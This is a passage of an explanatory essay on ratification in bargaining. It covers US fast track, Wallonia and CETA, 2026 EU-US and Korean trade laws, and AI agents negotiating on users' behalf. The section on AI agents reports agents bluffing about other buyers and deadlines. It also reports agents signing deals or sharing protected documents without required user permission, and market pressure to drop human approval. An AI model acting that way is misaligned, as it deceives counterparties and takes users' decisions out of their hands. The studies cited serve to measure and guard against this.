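They also suggest, as ideas for future research, that round budgets might act as commitment devices and profit checks as credible commitments. They didn't test either as a way to win better terms. The main experiment's ten-round maximum applied to both sides, so it can't show what happens when one side adopts its own budget. They deliberately left out human sign-off, so the study has no human veto to compare with a coded limit.

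A profit check that blocks only losses should provide little leverage. In the 100-unit example, it would stop the agent from accepting less than zero, which no counterparty expected anyway. The agent would get 60 instead of 50 only if the check required a margin large enough to rule out the even split and the principal could not turn it off.

Whether a round budget helps depends on who makes the last offer. Suppose the agent has to leave after its own third offer. If the counterparty knows this and has no alternative, that offer is take-it-or-leave-it, and the agent can ask for nearly everything. If the agent has to leave after hearing the counterparty's third offer, the counterparty has the advantage. In either case, a principal who can start a new session with a fresh budget hasn't committed to anything.

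### Patient or merely slow

In Humphreys's model, a ratifier who loses little by waiting can improve the terms. A manager who takes ten days to read a contract may look like that kind of ratifier, but could instead be busy, badly organised and in urgent need of the goods.

If every deal waits ten days for approval and each side loses 1 percent of its value per day, the 100 units are worth about 90 by the time the deal takes effect. The wait gives the counterparty no reason to offer more, because a better offer wouldn't shorten it.

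Slow approval can also hurt the side that needs it. Suppose the two sides alternate offers, and each day of delay reduces the deal's value by 2 percent for the principal and 1 percent for the counterparty. If each round takes a day, the counterparty has to offer the principal about 33 of the 100 units. If human review stretches each round to ten days, the counterparty has to offer only about 30, because the principal now has to wait ten days instead of one if it turns down the offer.

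A delay for human review gives the counterparty a reason to concede only if a better offer would avoid it. For example, two sides are splitting 100, and the agent can sign at once for 60 or more, while anything lower goes to a human who will eventually accept 50. The counterparty can keep 40 today or 50 later. If the deal loses 1 percent of its value to the counterparty each day, the counterparty will concede 60 only if the review would take at least 23 days. If the principal loses value at the same rate, a delay that long would reduce the principal's 50 to less than 40 in today's terms, so carrying out the threat would hurt the principal too.

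AI agents make the difference between patience and slowness easier to see. Liang and Xu point out that a round between agents takes seconds, while the length of the whole negotiation depends on things like human review and approval procedures. An agent can complete 50 rounds in a few minutes without showing that its principal could wait a month. A quick refusal from the principal, followed by a month without a new request, would be better evidence of patience than a slow approval.

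### What the other side's agent could check

People sometimes lie about who made a decision. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports on an ultimatum game in which the proposer could let a third person choose the offer, or choose it personally and blame the third person. The responder couldn't check which had happened, and a significant number of proposers lied. An agent's claim that "my user won't allow it" therefore needs evidence that the other party can check.

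The principal could sign a digital mandate stating that the agent may not accept less than 60. The other agent can check the signature almost instantly, which proves who issued the mandate and that nobody has altered it. But the principal could have signed a second mandate for 50, or could sign one later. The counterparty would therefore need a register that shows the only valid mandate and prevents changes until a stated date.

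Changing an agent's mandate needn't do any harm if the change comes early enough. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines two competing firms whose owners can revise their managers' contracts before the contracts become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, although many more outcomes become possible. An AI agent's mandate should therefore become fixed when the other side sees it.

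Even a perfect register covers only that agent. The principal might accept 50 directly by phone, or send another agent under a different company name. To rule this out, the principal would have to make any contract signed outside the register invalid. That is a legal matter, and inspecting the agent's software can't settle it.

The need for human approval is easier to document than a limit written into the agent, but what the human would refuse is harder to document. A company can publish a rule that its finance director must sign every contract above $10,000, and the other side's agent can then confirm that a contract without the signature doesn't bind the company. The rule backs up the claim "I have to ask my boss", but it doesn't show which terms the director would refuse.

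A record of past refusals is better evidence of whether the ratifier's requirement is real. In the earlier example with a single vote, the counterparty conceded 60 if it saw more than a 20 percent chance that the ratifier really required it. Suppose the counterparty starts at 10 percent and learns that the director once refused 50 in a similar deal. A director who requires 60 would always refuse 50, while a flexible one might refuse it a third of the time to look tough. The chance that the requirement is real rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3), or 25 percent, so the counterparty should concede.

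If flexible directors refuse half the time, a single refusal raises the chance that a director is inflexible to only 18 percent, which isn't enough. The record also has to include what happened after the refusal, since a director who refuses 50 on Monday and signs for 50 on Friday has shown the other side that it can get 50 by waiting.

The counterparty might also prefer not to look at the mandate, since an agent designed to ignore every mandate it receives can't respond to one. If the counterparty's own offer is also firm, the likely result is no deal.

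### Learning the human's minimum by questioning the agent

The other side's agent can directly ask the principal's agent what the principal would accept, and rephrase the question if it gets no answer. Whether this works depends partly on what the principal's agent knows. If the principal has told it "ask for 60, but I'd take 50", a careless reply can give away the 50. If the principal has told it only that they will decide on anything below 60, it has no lower number to reveal.

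An agent that doesn't know the human's limit may walk away from an offer of 55 that the human would have liked, or send the human a dozen hopeless offers to approve. In PRESENT, though, agents that also had their user's private information gained about as much from having a user as agents without it, so the agent may not lose much by knowing less.

A coded minimum of 60 is safer to reveal if it can't be changed, but a buyer who would have paid 65 has no reason to offer more than 60 after learning it.

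The counterparty can also learn the minimum by testing offers. If the agent answers immediately, the counterparty can offer 40, then 41, then 42, and stop at the first acceptance, finding the exact limit within seconds and paying no more than that. The agent can make this harder by refusing some acceptable offers early on or by ending the talks after a few bad ones.

A human approver slows such a search because each offer that tests the human's minimum needs a separate review. If a review takes a day, going from 40 to 60 one unit at a time takes three weeks, and the human may stop answering before then. The counterparty therefore has a reason to start with a serious offer, unless the agent speeds up the search by sharing its guesses about what the human would say.

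## Pressure on states to give up or speed up ratification

A ratifier who insists on 60 of the 100 units leaves the counterparty with 40 instead of 50. The counterparty would gain 10 units if the other side's negotiator could sign alone, so it has a reason to offer favours or make threats to get the ratification requirement dropped. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the ratifier will reject even a 60/40 deal, the counterparty can expect only 32 units, and its gain from dropping the requirement rises to 18.

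Sometimes both sides would do better without the ratifier. Say a legislature approves an even split of 100 points nine times in ten and otherwise blocks it over an unrelated quarrel. The legislature doesn't improve the terms, and each side can expect 45 points instead of 50.

But a counterparty can also lose by removing a ratifier. In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), the political scientist Lisa Martin argues that a legislature's involvement makes a country's international promises more credible and cooperation more stable. Suppose an unratified deal pays the counterparty 50 a year but has a 30 percent chance of collapsing at the end of each year. On average, it lasts 3.3 years and pays about 167 in total. A ratified deal that pays only 40 a year but has a 10 percent yearly risk of collapse lasts ten years on average and pays 400. With these payments, the counterparty should prefer the ratified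 deal whenever ratification cuts the yearly risk by more than a fifth. This advantage doesn't apply to a one-off purchase, of the kind an AI agent might make, because there are no later payments to lose.

The constrained side may also want to weaken its own ratifier if nobody will negotiate with it otherwise. If a foreign government would lose 5 units of goodwill at home by opening talks, and sees only a one-in-ten chance of getting 40 from a ratified deal, it will stay away, and the constrained side gains nothing from its ratifier's insistence on 60.

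Counterparties often ask a legislature to ratify sooner, which seems a smaller request than asking it to give up its vote. An earlier vote only brings the benefits forward if the terms are final, but haste can change terms that are still open, because the ratifier's leverage in Humphreys's model comes from being more patient than her negotiator. A counterparty that can make waiting worse for the ratifier, for instance by threatening a tariff, can therefore win back what she gained even though she keeps her right to refuse.

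### Agreements that Congress did not carry out

The US Constitution gives Congress authority over foreign trade, while the president conducts the negotiations. From 1934, Congress let presidents put tariff cuts into effect by proclamation, without a vote on each agreement. It renewed this authority in 1962 for the Kennedy Round, the world trade talks of 1964–67. The authority covered only tariffs, but the administration also negotiated agreements on two other trade barriers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

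The American Selling Price was a way of valuing certain imported chemicals, mostly dyes and pigments. Customs officers charged the tariff on the American producers' price, which was usually higher than the importer's. If an imported dye was worth $1 and the American version $2, a 40 percent tariff came to 80 cents, or 80 percent of the import's value. The American negotiators agreed to end this practice if Congress approved. The Harvard Crimson's *Obstacle to International Trade* described the chemical industry as "feverishly lobbying" against the repeal.

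The other was a code on antidumping duties, which countries charge on goods that foreign companies sell abroad for less than at home. The United States and 17 other countries signed it on 30 June 1967. A resolution before the Senate declared that the code conflicted with American law and should take effect only when Congress passed legislation to implement it (US Tariff Commission, 1968).

Congress did not repeal the American Selling Price, and in 1968 it told officials to follow existing law wherever the code conflicted with it. The European governments had protected themselves on chemicals by making some of their tariff cuts conditional on the repeal. A US Senate report later acknowledged that the failure to implement Kennedy Round agreements had damaged American negotiating credibility.

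### What fast track removes

In the Trade Act of 1974, Congress tried to restore that credibility with a procedure known as *fast track*, later renamed trade promotion authority. As Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi (2007) describe in *Fast Track Authority and International Trade Negotiations*, Congress must approve agreements on non-tariff barriers but can't amend them. Each house can debate the bill for at most 20 hours, and the whole process can take at most 90 legislative days. In return, the president has to state his objectives in advance and consult Congress during the talks.

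Fast track therefore removes amendments and delay but keeps Congress's veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Fast Track for Trade Agreements* explains that Congress can still enact or reject the bill but can't alter it or decline to act. For non-tariff barriers, the 1974 Act made the veto more explicit by ruling out proclamations.

While Congress was drafting the Act, the Senate Finance Committee reported that trading partners were unwilling to negotiate without some assurance of a decision within a definite time. A partner that expects amendments also has a reason to withhold its best offer. If it can concede at most 60 and thinks Congress will demand another 10 after the signing, it will offer only 50 during the negotiations.

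That is pressure for speed and finality, but Conconi and colleagues argue that partners can also get better terms under fast track. In their model, when Congress can amend a deal, a foreign government in effect bargains with the majority in Congress, because the president's team has to anticipate its amendments. Under fast track, the foreign government bargains with the president, who represents the whole country. When most members come from districts that compete with imports, Congress is less willing than the president to lower American tariffs, so the United States gets better terms without fast track. Fast track gets the United States better terms when most members come from exporting districts, because Congress then wants a deal more than the president does.

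Some members who want the same things as the president may therefore vote against fast track, so that a more protectionist Congress does the bargaining. They would be applying the Schelling conjecture to their own president. Conconi and colleagues tested the model on every fast-track vote from 1974 to 2002 and found that members were significantly less likely to support fast track the more their districts specialised in industries that compete with imports. The result supports the model's account of how members vote, but it doesn't show that the United States gets better trade deals without fast track.

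Celik, Karabay and McLaren (2020), in *Fast-Track Authority*, explain why a partner might refuse to start talks without fast-track authority. Firms in a smaller country often prepare for the American market before an agreement takes effect. In a simplified version of their argument, Mexican firms spend 20 on better products and new packaging, expecting access worth 50. Congress then amends the agreement so that access is worth only 5. Mexico accepts, since 5 is better than nothing and the 20 is already spent, but it ends up 15 worse off than if the talks had never begun. A Mexican government that foresees this won't negotiate unless Congress first gives up the power to amend, in which case both countries can gain.

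Hermann von Bertrab, Mexico's chief negotiator on the North American Free Trade Agreement, held a similar view. Celik and colleagues quote him as writing that foreign countries would otherwise "hesitate even to begin the process of negotiations." In their model, the United States makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and they note that the problem would be milder if Mexico had some bargaining power. They admit that Congress could repeal fast track just before a vote, but assume that the damage to its own reputation would deter Congress from doing so.

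Comparing deals made with and without fast track would help decide between these accounts, but very few were made without it. Celik and colleagues name only two agreements negotiated entirely without it, a 1965 pact with Canada on cars and the free trade agreement with Jordan. The United States also negotiated the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a deal with countries around the Pacific, before fast track was in place, but everyone expected Congress to grant it in time for the vote.

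In June 2015, the House of Representatives voted down a bill that President Obama needed to get trade promotion authority. The journalist Timothy Lee argued that the vote weakened Obama, because Japan, Australia and Chile would make painful concessions only if they thought Congress would ratify the result. Farrell, in *Why losing a trade vote in Congress may strengthen America’s bargaining position*, replied that the Schelling conjecture implies the opposite, and quoted Schelling on an executive whose position Congress has fixed by law. The quotation doesn't quite fit, because the vote left Congress free to change whatever foreign governments agreed to, rather than fixing a position they could see. The dispute was never properly tested, because Obama signed the authority into law on 29 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) and the Role of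 Congress in Trade Policy* (2015), and the United States later withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership.

In Tarar's models, a constraint gives a nationally elected president an advantage, which is a reason to keep the veto, but uncertainty can cause delays, which are a reason to want clear rules and a deadline. Fast track comes close to combining all three, though its deadline applies to the vote in Congress and not to the talks, where Tarar's delays occur. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network proposes going further by granting fast-track authority only for named countries and issues, which it argues could strengthen the American position.

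The veto has also let Congress obtain changes that fast track is supposed to rule out. Members could not amend a trade bill, but they could make clear that the original deal would fail. After Democrats won control of Congress in 2006, they insisted on stronger labour and environmental terms in deals with Peru, Colombia, Panama and South Korea. In 2008 the House suspended the timetable for the Colombian agreement. South Korea signed its deal in 2007 but had to accept a slower cut in American car tariffs in 2010 before Congress approved the agreement in 2011. Shapiro and Brainard (2001), in *Fast track trade promotion authority*, had called the procedure's legal guarantees "technically fragile" and attributed its power to a political understanding between Congress and the president. According to PolicyRisk, the authority expired on 1 July 2021 and Congress has not renewed it.

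### Wallonia and the agreement with Canada

The European Commission negotiates trade deals for all members of the European Union, but until recently many of these deals, including the agreement with Canada known as CETA, also needed approval in every member state. Belgium's federal government could not sign CETA without the consent of the country's regional parliaments, and on 14 October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a region of about 3.6 million people, refused.

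Walloon politicians worried about farm imports and objected to a planned investment court, where foreign companies could seek compensation from governments. Canada and the other EU governments wanted to sign at a summit on 27 October. EU leaders gave Belgium a few days to settle the matter, and the Canadian trade minister walked out of talks with the Walloon government. The summit did not take place, but the Belgian governments reached a compromise on the 27th, and the EU and Canada signed on the 30th.

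Wallonia was under pressure to approve the agreement quickly. Nobody was asking it for new concessions, and it used the deadline to seek some of its own. Belgium promised to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the investment court was compatible with EU law. Wallonia and several other Belgian authorities declared that they did not intend to ratify the agreement with the investment court in its existing form. The compromise also provided for a safeguard for farmers and regular studies of the agreement's effects. A joint statement that the EU and Canada had been preparing before the refusal explained how they understood the text.

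The text of the agreement did not change, so Canada gave up very little. Rewriting it would have invited the other EU members to make their own demands, so Wallonia had to settle for promises about how the EU and Belgium would act. The Court of Justice approved the investment court in 2019, but Wallonia had consented only to signing the agreement and kept its right to refuse ratification. By 2024, 17 member states had ratified the agreement, and Belgium was among the ten that had not.

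### Deals that skip the national parliaments

Small risks of refusal add up when many parliaments must agree. If each of 27 countries had an independent 2 percent chance of rejecting a deal, the chance that all would approve it would be only 58 percent. A counterparty negotiating such a deal has good reason to ask whether the Commission can deliver what it signs.

In 2017, the Court of Justice found in an opinion on the EU's agreement with Singapore that the EU could conclude almost all of a modern trade deal by itself, without ratification by each member state. The main exceptions were certain kinds of investment and the settlement of disputes between investors and governments. The Commission has since tended to put these subjects in a separate agreement or leave them out. The trade agreements with Japan, Singapore, Vietnam and New Zealand took effect without votes in the national parliaments.

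These *EU-only* agreements still need approval from the European Parliament and the member governments in the Council. The EU has given up one layer of ratification to make its signature more reliable. It probably lost little leverage, judging by how little Wallonia extracted from Canada. National and regional parliaments lost much more, since they can no longer hold up a trade deal over an issue that matters mainly to them.

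*Provisional application* weakens ratification without abolishing it. Most of CETA has applied since 21 September 2017, while the investment court waits until every member state has ratified. Canadian exporters therefore lose little when a national parliament delays. A refusal would also take away trade that companies already depend on, which is harder than turning down something new. The Cypriot parliament voted against the agreement in 2020, but the government did not formally notify the EU, and provisional application continued. The remaining parliaments can block the investment court but have little influence over the rest of the agreement.

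Giving up ratification and speeding it up both address a counterparty's fear that a signed deal will fail. Both also reduce what a national parliament could have added to the terms, although the obvious motives were speed and certainty.

### The European Parliament's conditions in 2026

In July 2025, at Turnberry in Scotland, President Trump and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed that the United States would charge a 15 percent tariff on most EU goods and the EU would remove its duties on American industrial goods. Removing those duties required legislation, which the European Parliament can amend as well as reject.

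The law took almost a year. Trump's demands regarding Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, delayed it, as did a US Supreme Court ruling against many of his tariffs. The Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026, by 417 votes to 154. It wanted the EU's tariff cuts to begin only after the United States had kept its side of the deal, according to News' *EU lawmakers set strict conditions for lowering tariffs on US goods* (2026). American threats had also made the Parliament more demanding. It wanted the power to suspend the cuts if Washington threatened a member state's territory, which Bernd Lange, who chairs its trade committee, said was a response to the tensions over Greenland, as Business Standard's *European Parliament approves US trade deal but adds safeguard clauses* reports.

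The Parliament then had to agree on a final text with the member governments, which it did in May. Trump had warned that he would impose "much higher" tariffs if the EU did not act by 4 July, according to HuffPost Greece's *Ευρωκοινοβούλιο*. On 16 June, the Parliament approved the law by 440 votes to 151.

| Issue | Parliament's position in March | Law approved in June |
|---|---|---|
| American tariffs on products containing steel and aluminium | EU cuts wait until the US lowers its tariffs to 15% on products with less than half metal content | Commission may suspend EU cuts if US tariffs on steel and aluminium derivatives are still above 15% after 31 December 2026 |
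| Expiry of the EU's cuts | 31 March 2028 | 31 December 2029, unless renewed |
| Surges in American imports | Commission may suspend cuts if, for example, a 10% rise risks harming an industry | Commission may investigate and counter surges that threaten serious injury |

The Parliament conceded on timing. Under the June law, the EU makes its cuts and may withdraw them later, and the cuts last 21 months longer than the Parliament had wanted. Pala (2026), in *European Parliament approves long-delayed EU-US trade agreement*, explains that the final version was still stricter than the Commission's original proposal, which had no expiry date. Lange said the Parliament had won important safeguards under considerable pressure.

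It is hard to tell how much of the retreat Trump's deadline caused, because the member governments were also bargaining with the Parliament. The stricter conditions seem never to have been essential to most members of the Parliament, since the milder law got 23 more votes than the position in March.

Trump's deadline was meant to speed up ratification, and he threatened the EU with worse consequences if it refused. The Parliament's changes dealt with how long the EU's concessions would last and when it could withdraw them, but did not lower the 15 percent tariff that the United States charges on most EU exports. Washington seems to have cared more about getting the law passed than about the safeguards. After the March vote, which added the strict version of the safeguards, the American ambassador to the EU welcomed the "stability and predictability" the law would bring.

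Martin's argument about legislatures and durable promises also applies to the American side. Trump had relied largely on emergency powers for his tariffs, and the Supreme Court ruling left Europeans unsure what would replace them. If Congress had approved the agreement, the Europeans might have had less reason to insist on an expiry date and a right to suspend. The June law still needed the Council's formal approval, which HuffPost Greece reported was due on 26 June, eight days before Trump's deadline.

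### South Korea's investment law

South Korea also needed a new law to carry out its side of a tariff deal. In an agreement completed in November 2025, it pledged to invest $350 billion in the United States, including $150 billion in shipbuilding, and the United States lowered its tariff on Korean goods from 25 to 15 percent. President Lee Jae Myung's party introduced a bill that month to carry out the pledge, but opposition members of the National Assembly worried about its effect on the economy.

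In January 2026, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Korean cars, medicines and other goods back to 25 percent because the bill had not passed. The Assembly responded in February by setting up a special committee of 16 members with 30 days to deal with the legislation, according to KBS World's *National Assembly to Form Special Committee to Push US Investment Bill Forward*. A member of the main opposition party chaired it. In March the Assembly passed the law by 226 votes to 8.

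The January threat was meant to make the Assembly act faster, since the two governments had already settled the amount. WTOP News' *South Korean lawmakers pass law to manage Seoul’s pledge of $350 billion* (2026) reports little gain for the Assembly from its delay. The law created a public corporation to review and select projects with input from both countries' trade authorities. The November agreement already included a limit of $20 billion a year to protect Korea's currency reserves. Son Sol, a member of a small opposition party, complained that the law did not give the legislature enough power to reject investments that were against Korean interests.

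The pressure continued after the law passed. A few hours before the vote, the Trump administration had opened a new trade investigation that could lead to tariffs on Korea and other countries. In September a Korean lawmaker said Washington was pushing for more than the agreed $350 billion in investment, according to The Korea Times' *US pressing Seoul to expand investment beyond promised $350 billion* (2026). If the lawmaker was right, the United States had moved from asking for faster action to asking for better terms.

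The government still planned to brief the Assembly on the first project, according to The Korea Herald's *Gov't to brief Nat'l Assembly on 1st US-bound investment project* (2026). Korean negotiators could cite that briefing when resisting American demands, but a briefing gives them less leverage than a vote that might fail. On 21 September, the two governments were still arguing over the terms of the investment, The Korea Herald's *Seoul, Washington still in tough negotiations over investment projects* (2026) reports.

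Korea hurried its own law through to satisfy the US president, who had not needed a vote in Congress to make the deal. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and Lee (2026), in *Seoul’s $350B US investment pledge faces a second set of rules*, expects the change to affect South Korea's economic relationship with Washington. Congress may now complicate the deal, and Korea may have to satisfy its demands as well.

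## Pressure to remove human approval from bargaining between AI agents

When two AI agents bargain, waiting for a person to approve the deal can take much longer than the bargaining. Liang and Xu's agents reached a deal in about three rounds. Their deals captured about 95 percent of the possible gains, but only about 66 percent after discounting for delay. Liang and Xu discounted each round far more steeply than the few seconds it takes would justify, but a deal for fresh fish or tonight's hotel room could lose that much value during a day's wait for approval.

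A counterparty therefore has an honest reason to dislike human approval, besides the 10 units it could gain by removing a ratifier who insists on 60 out of 100.

### Demands, discounts and deadlines

The counterparty could refuse to bargain with any agent that has to check with its user. This threat is hard to believe if the counterparty has nobody else to deal with, because it would be risking a share of 40 in the hope of getting 50. The user can also respond by letting the agent sign at once for 60 or more. This removes the delay and keeps the terms, provided the counterparty believes the user won't lower the limit later. If the counterparty still objects, it presumably wanted better terms as well as a faster answer.

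A discount for signing immediately is more tempting. Suppose the counterparty expects to concede 60 once the user has looked at the deal, and offers 55 if the agent signs now. That is 5 units less than the user could expect to get by waiting, though it is better than an even split. Accepting makes sense only if waiting for approval is risky. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the talks fail while the user decides, the 60 is worth 54 on average, and the user should take the 55. Sometimes the counterparty does benefit from a faster deal. If it would lose 3 units from a day's delay, it gains by signing today at anything below 63, so an offer of 61 would benefit both sides.

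Agents seem to differ in how much they would give up to close a deal sooner. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), where language models trade with one another, agents using a large Gemini model accepted offers while the best buying and selling prices were still about 50 cents apart. Agents using a large GPT model mostly waited until the gap had almost closed. A small discount for skipping human approval would therefore probably persuade the Gemini agents more often.

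The counterparty can also set a deadline that the user is likely to miss. For example, it might offer 50, valid for ten minutes, while the user is asleep. An agent that cannot sign lets the offer lapse, and both sides get nothing. If the counterparty has no other partner, it then has good reason to repeat the offer in the morning. Such a deadline works only on an agent that can sign. But a user who wakes to find that a good offer has expired may give the agent more authority next time, even if the deadline was a bluff.

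Bluffs of this kind already occur between agents. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that threatened to turn to other buyers in a game that had none. Liu tested a fake deadline by having the other side announce an "exploding" offer that in fact kept improving. Averaged over the 17 models he tested, agents got the right outcome without breaching a duty in 37 percent of these negotiations, not significantly different from the 38 percent when the other side was cooperative. But no agent had to choose between asking the user and losing the offer, because asking took only one of its ten turns, so the result provides little evidence about how agents handle real deadlines.

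Some agents skipped approval even without a deadline. They signed a deal or shared a protected document without the required permission in 2 to 23 percent of Liu's negotiations, depending on the model. Liu tested a software check on only one model. It blocked unauthorised steps and prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements. A user who wants to keep the final say can therefore have software enforce it, whatever the other side tells the agent.

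### One slow buyer among fast ones

Competition may put more pressure on human approval than any demand to remove it. Suppose a seller has one used van, and selling it creates 100 units of gain for the seller and buyer to divide. Three of the four interested buyers have agents that can sign now and will accept an even split. The fourth buyer's agent needs a day to get approval from a manager who insists on 60. The seller can have 50 today or 40 tomorrow, so it sells to one of the three, and the fourth buyer gets nothing.

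A less demanding manager would still put the fourth buyer at a disadvantage. Suppose the seller loses 2 percent of its share by waiting a day, the manager refuses one deal in ten, and the other buyers will have found other vans by tomorrow. The seller should wait only if the fourth buyer leaves it at least about 57 units, since 57 × 0.9 × 0.98 is just over 50. The fourth buyer then keeps 43 units, compared with 50 if its agent were free to sign. The need for approval therefore loses the buyer 7 units here, although it gained the buyer 10 against a seller with no alternative.

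In this version, all four buyers choose whether to keep the requirement that their managers approve the deal. The seller prefers a buyer that can sign now, picks at random if several are equally quick, and bargains only with the one it picks. A buyer that gets the van keeps 60 if it needs approval and 50 if it doesn't. The table shows what one buyer keeps on average, counting the times it isn't picked.

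| What the other three buyers do | If this buyer keeps approval | If this buyer drops it |
|---|---|---|
| All keep approval | 15 | 50 |
| One drops it | 0 | 25 |
| Two drop it | 0 | 16.7 |
| All drop it | 0 | 12.5 |

Each buyer does better by dropping human approval, whatever the others do. But if all four drop it, they average 12.5, compared with 15 if they all keep it.

They lose even more if the seller lets them bid against each other. While every manager insists on 60, no buyer can offer the seller more than 40, so the managers work like an agreement among the buyers not to outbid one another. A buyer that drops approval can win the van by offering 41. Once two have dropped it, they can push the price up until the seller gets nearly all of the 100 units. (The seller would call this healthy competition, and it would have a point.)

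The example assumes that there is only one van. A software company can sell licences to three fast buyers today and to the slow one tomorrow, so the slow buyer loses only a day. The example also assumes that sellers care more about speed or price than about who the buyer is. None of the games in PRESENT has rival buyers, so Pan and colleagues' results can't show whether competition would lead users to give up approval.

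### How strongly agents favour the first offer

An agent that always takes the first acceptable offer would put even more pressure on slow traders. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market to study how agents choose. An assistant agent looks for a restaurant or contractor for a customer, asks several businesses' agents about prices and services, and pays for one of their proposals. Each customer needs particular items and features, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating, and gains nothing from a purchase that lacks any of them.

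The assistants chose the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though the advantage was smaller with GPT-4.1, which chose the first contractor's proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. The leading models showed almost no preference for businesses listed first in the search results, so arrival order seems to have mattered much more than list order.

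These selection rates don't show how much better a late proposal would have to be to win. If three proposals are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the agent takes the first. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but more recent work still treats order as a problem. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, interprets a model's choices as preferences only if the model passes a check for the first-proposal effect. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) finds that AI shopping agents are strongly biased towards options that come first.

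Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses could end up competing on response speed at the expense of price and quality. A caterer who personally checks every quote before her agent sends it would lose most of her customers to a rival whose agent replies in seconds. Ratification would avoid this delay because it comes after the bargaining. Her agent could send a quote at once and say that she has to confirm the order, so her quote would still be among the first to arrive. Nobody in Magentic Marketplace has to confirm anything, so the experiment doesn't test whether customers' agents would accept such a quote or move on to the next business.

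On the customer's side, approval might correct the bias. Suppose three caterers who all meet the customer's needs quote $300, $270 and $240, and their quotes arrive in random order. An agent that accepts the first quote pays $270 on average. If the customer reviews the quotes in the evening, after all three have arrived, she can choose the $240 one. This saves her $30 on average, and she gets the saving by comparing offers, without threatening to refuse any.

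This works only if the agent collects the quotes and shows them to her. When agents made the choice themselves, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early proposals from them. The researchers favour designs in which agents assist people instead of replacing them, particularly when the stakes are high.

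### A market without sign-off

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) left out human approval from the start. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings on the office messaging system, each with a budget of $100. Claude, Anthropic's model, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. The agents then traded without consulting the employees or asking them to approve deals. In a footnote, Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way in the real world.

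The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person. One employee's agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. He would surely have refused if asked to approve the purchase.

A poor price is harder to catch. Anthropic also ran three copies of the market without exchanging any goods, and in two of them it randomly gave some people a weaker model. The weaker model sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while the stronger one got $65 for it from the same buyer. An owner asked to approve the $38 sale would not have known that $65 was possible. In a survey afterwards, participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair on average, although the weaker model got worse prices, so they would probably have approved most of the bad deals.

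Project Deal shows that a market of this kind can work without human approval, at least among colleagues trading cheap goods. It had no version with approval, so it can't show how many deals approval would have prevented or how it would have affected prices. No trader pressured another to give up approval, either.

Users may also stop approving deals because they find it tiresome. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* observes that repeated requests for permission cause friction and that users sometimes ignore them. Anthropic's coding tool lets users approve a whole plan before the agent starts, instead of each action. In a negotiation, approving a plan beforehand would be closer to setting a coded limit than to ratifying the deal. If that limit were softer than the user's final answer would have been, the counterparty would gain from the change without having done anything to cause it.

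### Payment rules with and without a person present

Card payments were designed for people who click "buy" themselves, so companies have had to write new rules for purchases by agents. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, an open standard for recording what a user has authorised. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* distinguishes purchases made with the human present from those made without.

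| | Human present | Human not present |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | the exact items and price | conditions, such as the kind of item and a budget |
| When the user approves | after the merchant has prepared the order | before the agent completes an order |
| Who signs the final purchase | the user | the agent, using authority the user signed earlier |
| What the merchant checks | that the user approved this order | that the order meets the user's conditions |

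A purchase with the human present is a small ratification, because the merchant first signs the order, committing itself to supply the goods, and the user can still refuse. When the human is absent, the conditions the user set in advance work like a limit coded into the agent. A user who has authorised two concert tickets for up to $1,000 can let the agent accept an offer that lasts one minute. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that this authority expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids the agent from presenting another authorisation of this kind until the agent has proof that the merchant rejected the previous one.

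Putting the conditions in writing can also weaken the user's position by revealing their budget to the merchant. In the ticket example from AP2's first version, the merchant receives the signed request, including the $1,000 budget. A merchant that would have accepted $800 then knows it can ask for more. Version 0.2 puts the budget in a separate record for the companies that handle the payment, which should help, although a merchant may process its own payments. For now, the disclosure matters mainly if the price is negotiable, and the first version listed real-time negotiation between buyers' and sellers' agents only as a long-term goal.

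AP2 doesn't specify who pays when a purchase goes wrong. The first version leaves this to each payment network's rules, but suggests that liability should nearly always fall on the user, the merchant or the bank that issued the card. Version 0.2 says the signed records can serve as evidence, but doesn't cover how disputes are handled.

The evidence in a dispute depends on what the user approved. If an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user signs the order anyway, the merchant presumably has the better case, because it can show that the user agreed to blue. If the agent exceeds the budget while the user is away, the user presumably has the better case, because the records show that the agent broke the user's conditions. If the agent buys something that meets every condition but that the user dislikes, the signed conditions seem to favour the merchant.

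### Why sellers may ask for approval

Bargaining theory predicts that a counterparty would demand the removal of human approval in order to weaken the other side, but no such case is documented in these experiments or in AP2. AP2 lets merchants do the opposite. A merchant that is unsure what an absent user wants can insist that the user come back and confirm.

In the concert example, three kinds of seat meet the user's conditions. The merchant can sell the cheapest seat immediately or ask the user to choose. Under AP2's first version, merchants deciding whether to ask are expected to weigh the sales they would lose against the returns and complaints they would avoid.

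Suppose a shop earns $10 on each completed sale and loses $40 on each return. Without confirmation, 8 of every 100 orders come back, so the shop makes 92 × $10 − 8 × $40, or $600. If it asks for confirmation, 15 of the 100 customers never answer, but only 2 percent of the remaining 85 orders come back, so it makes about $765. If a return costs only $10, the shop does better not to ask, because it makes $840 without confirmation and about $816 with it. Sellers of goods that are expensive to take back, or of services they can't take back, therefore have the most reason to want a person's approval.

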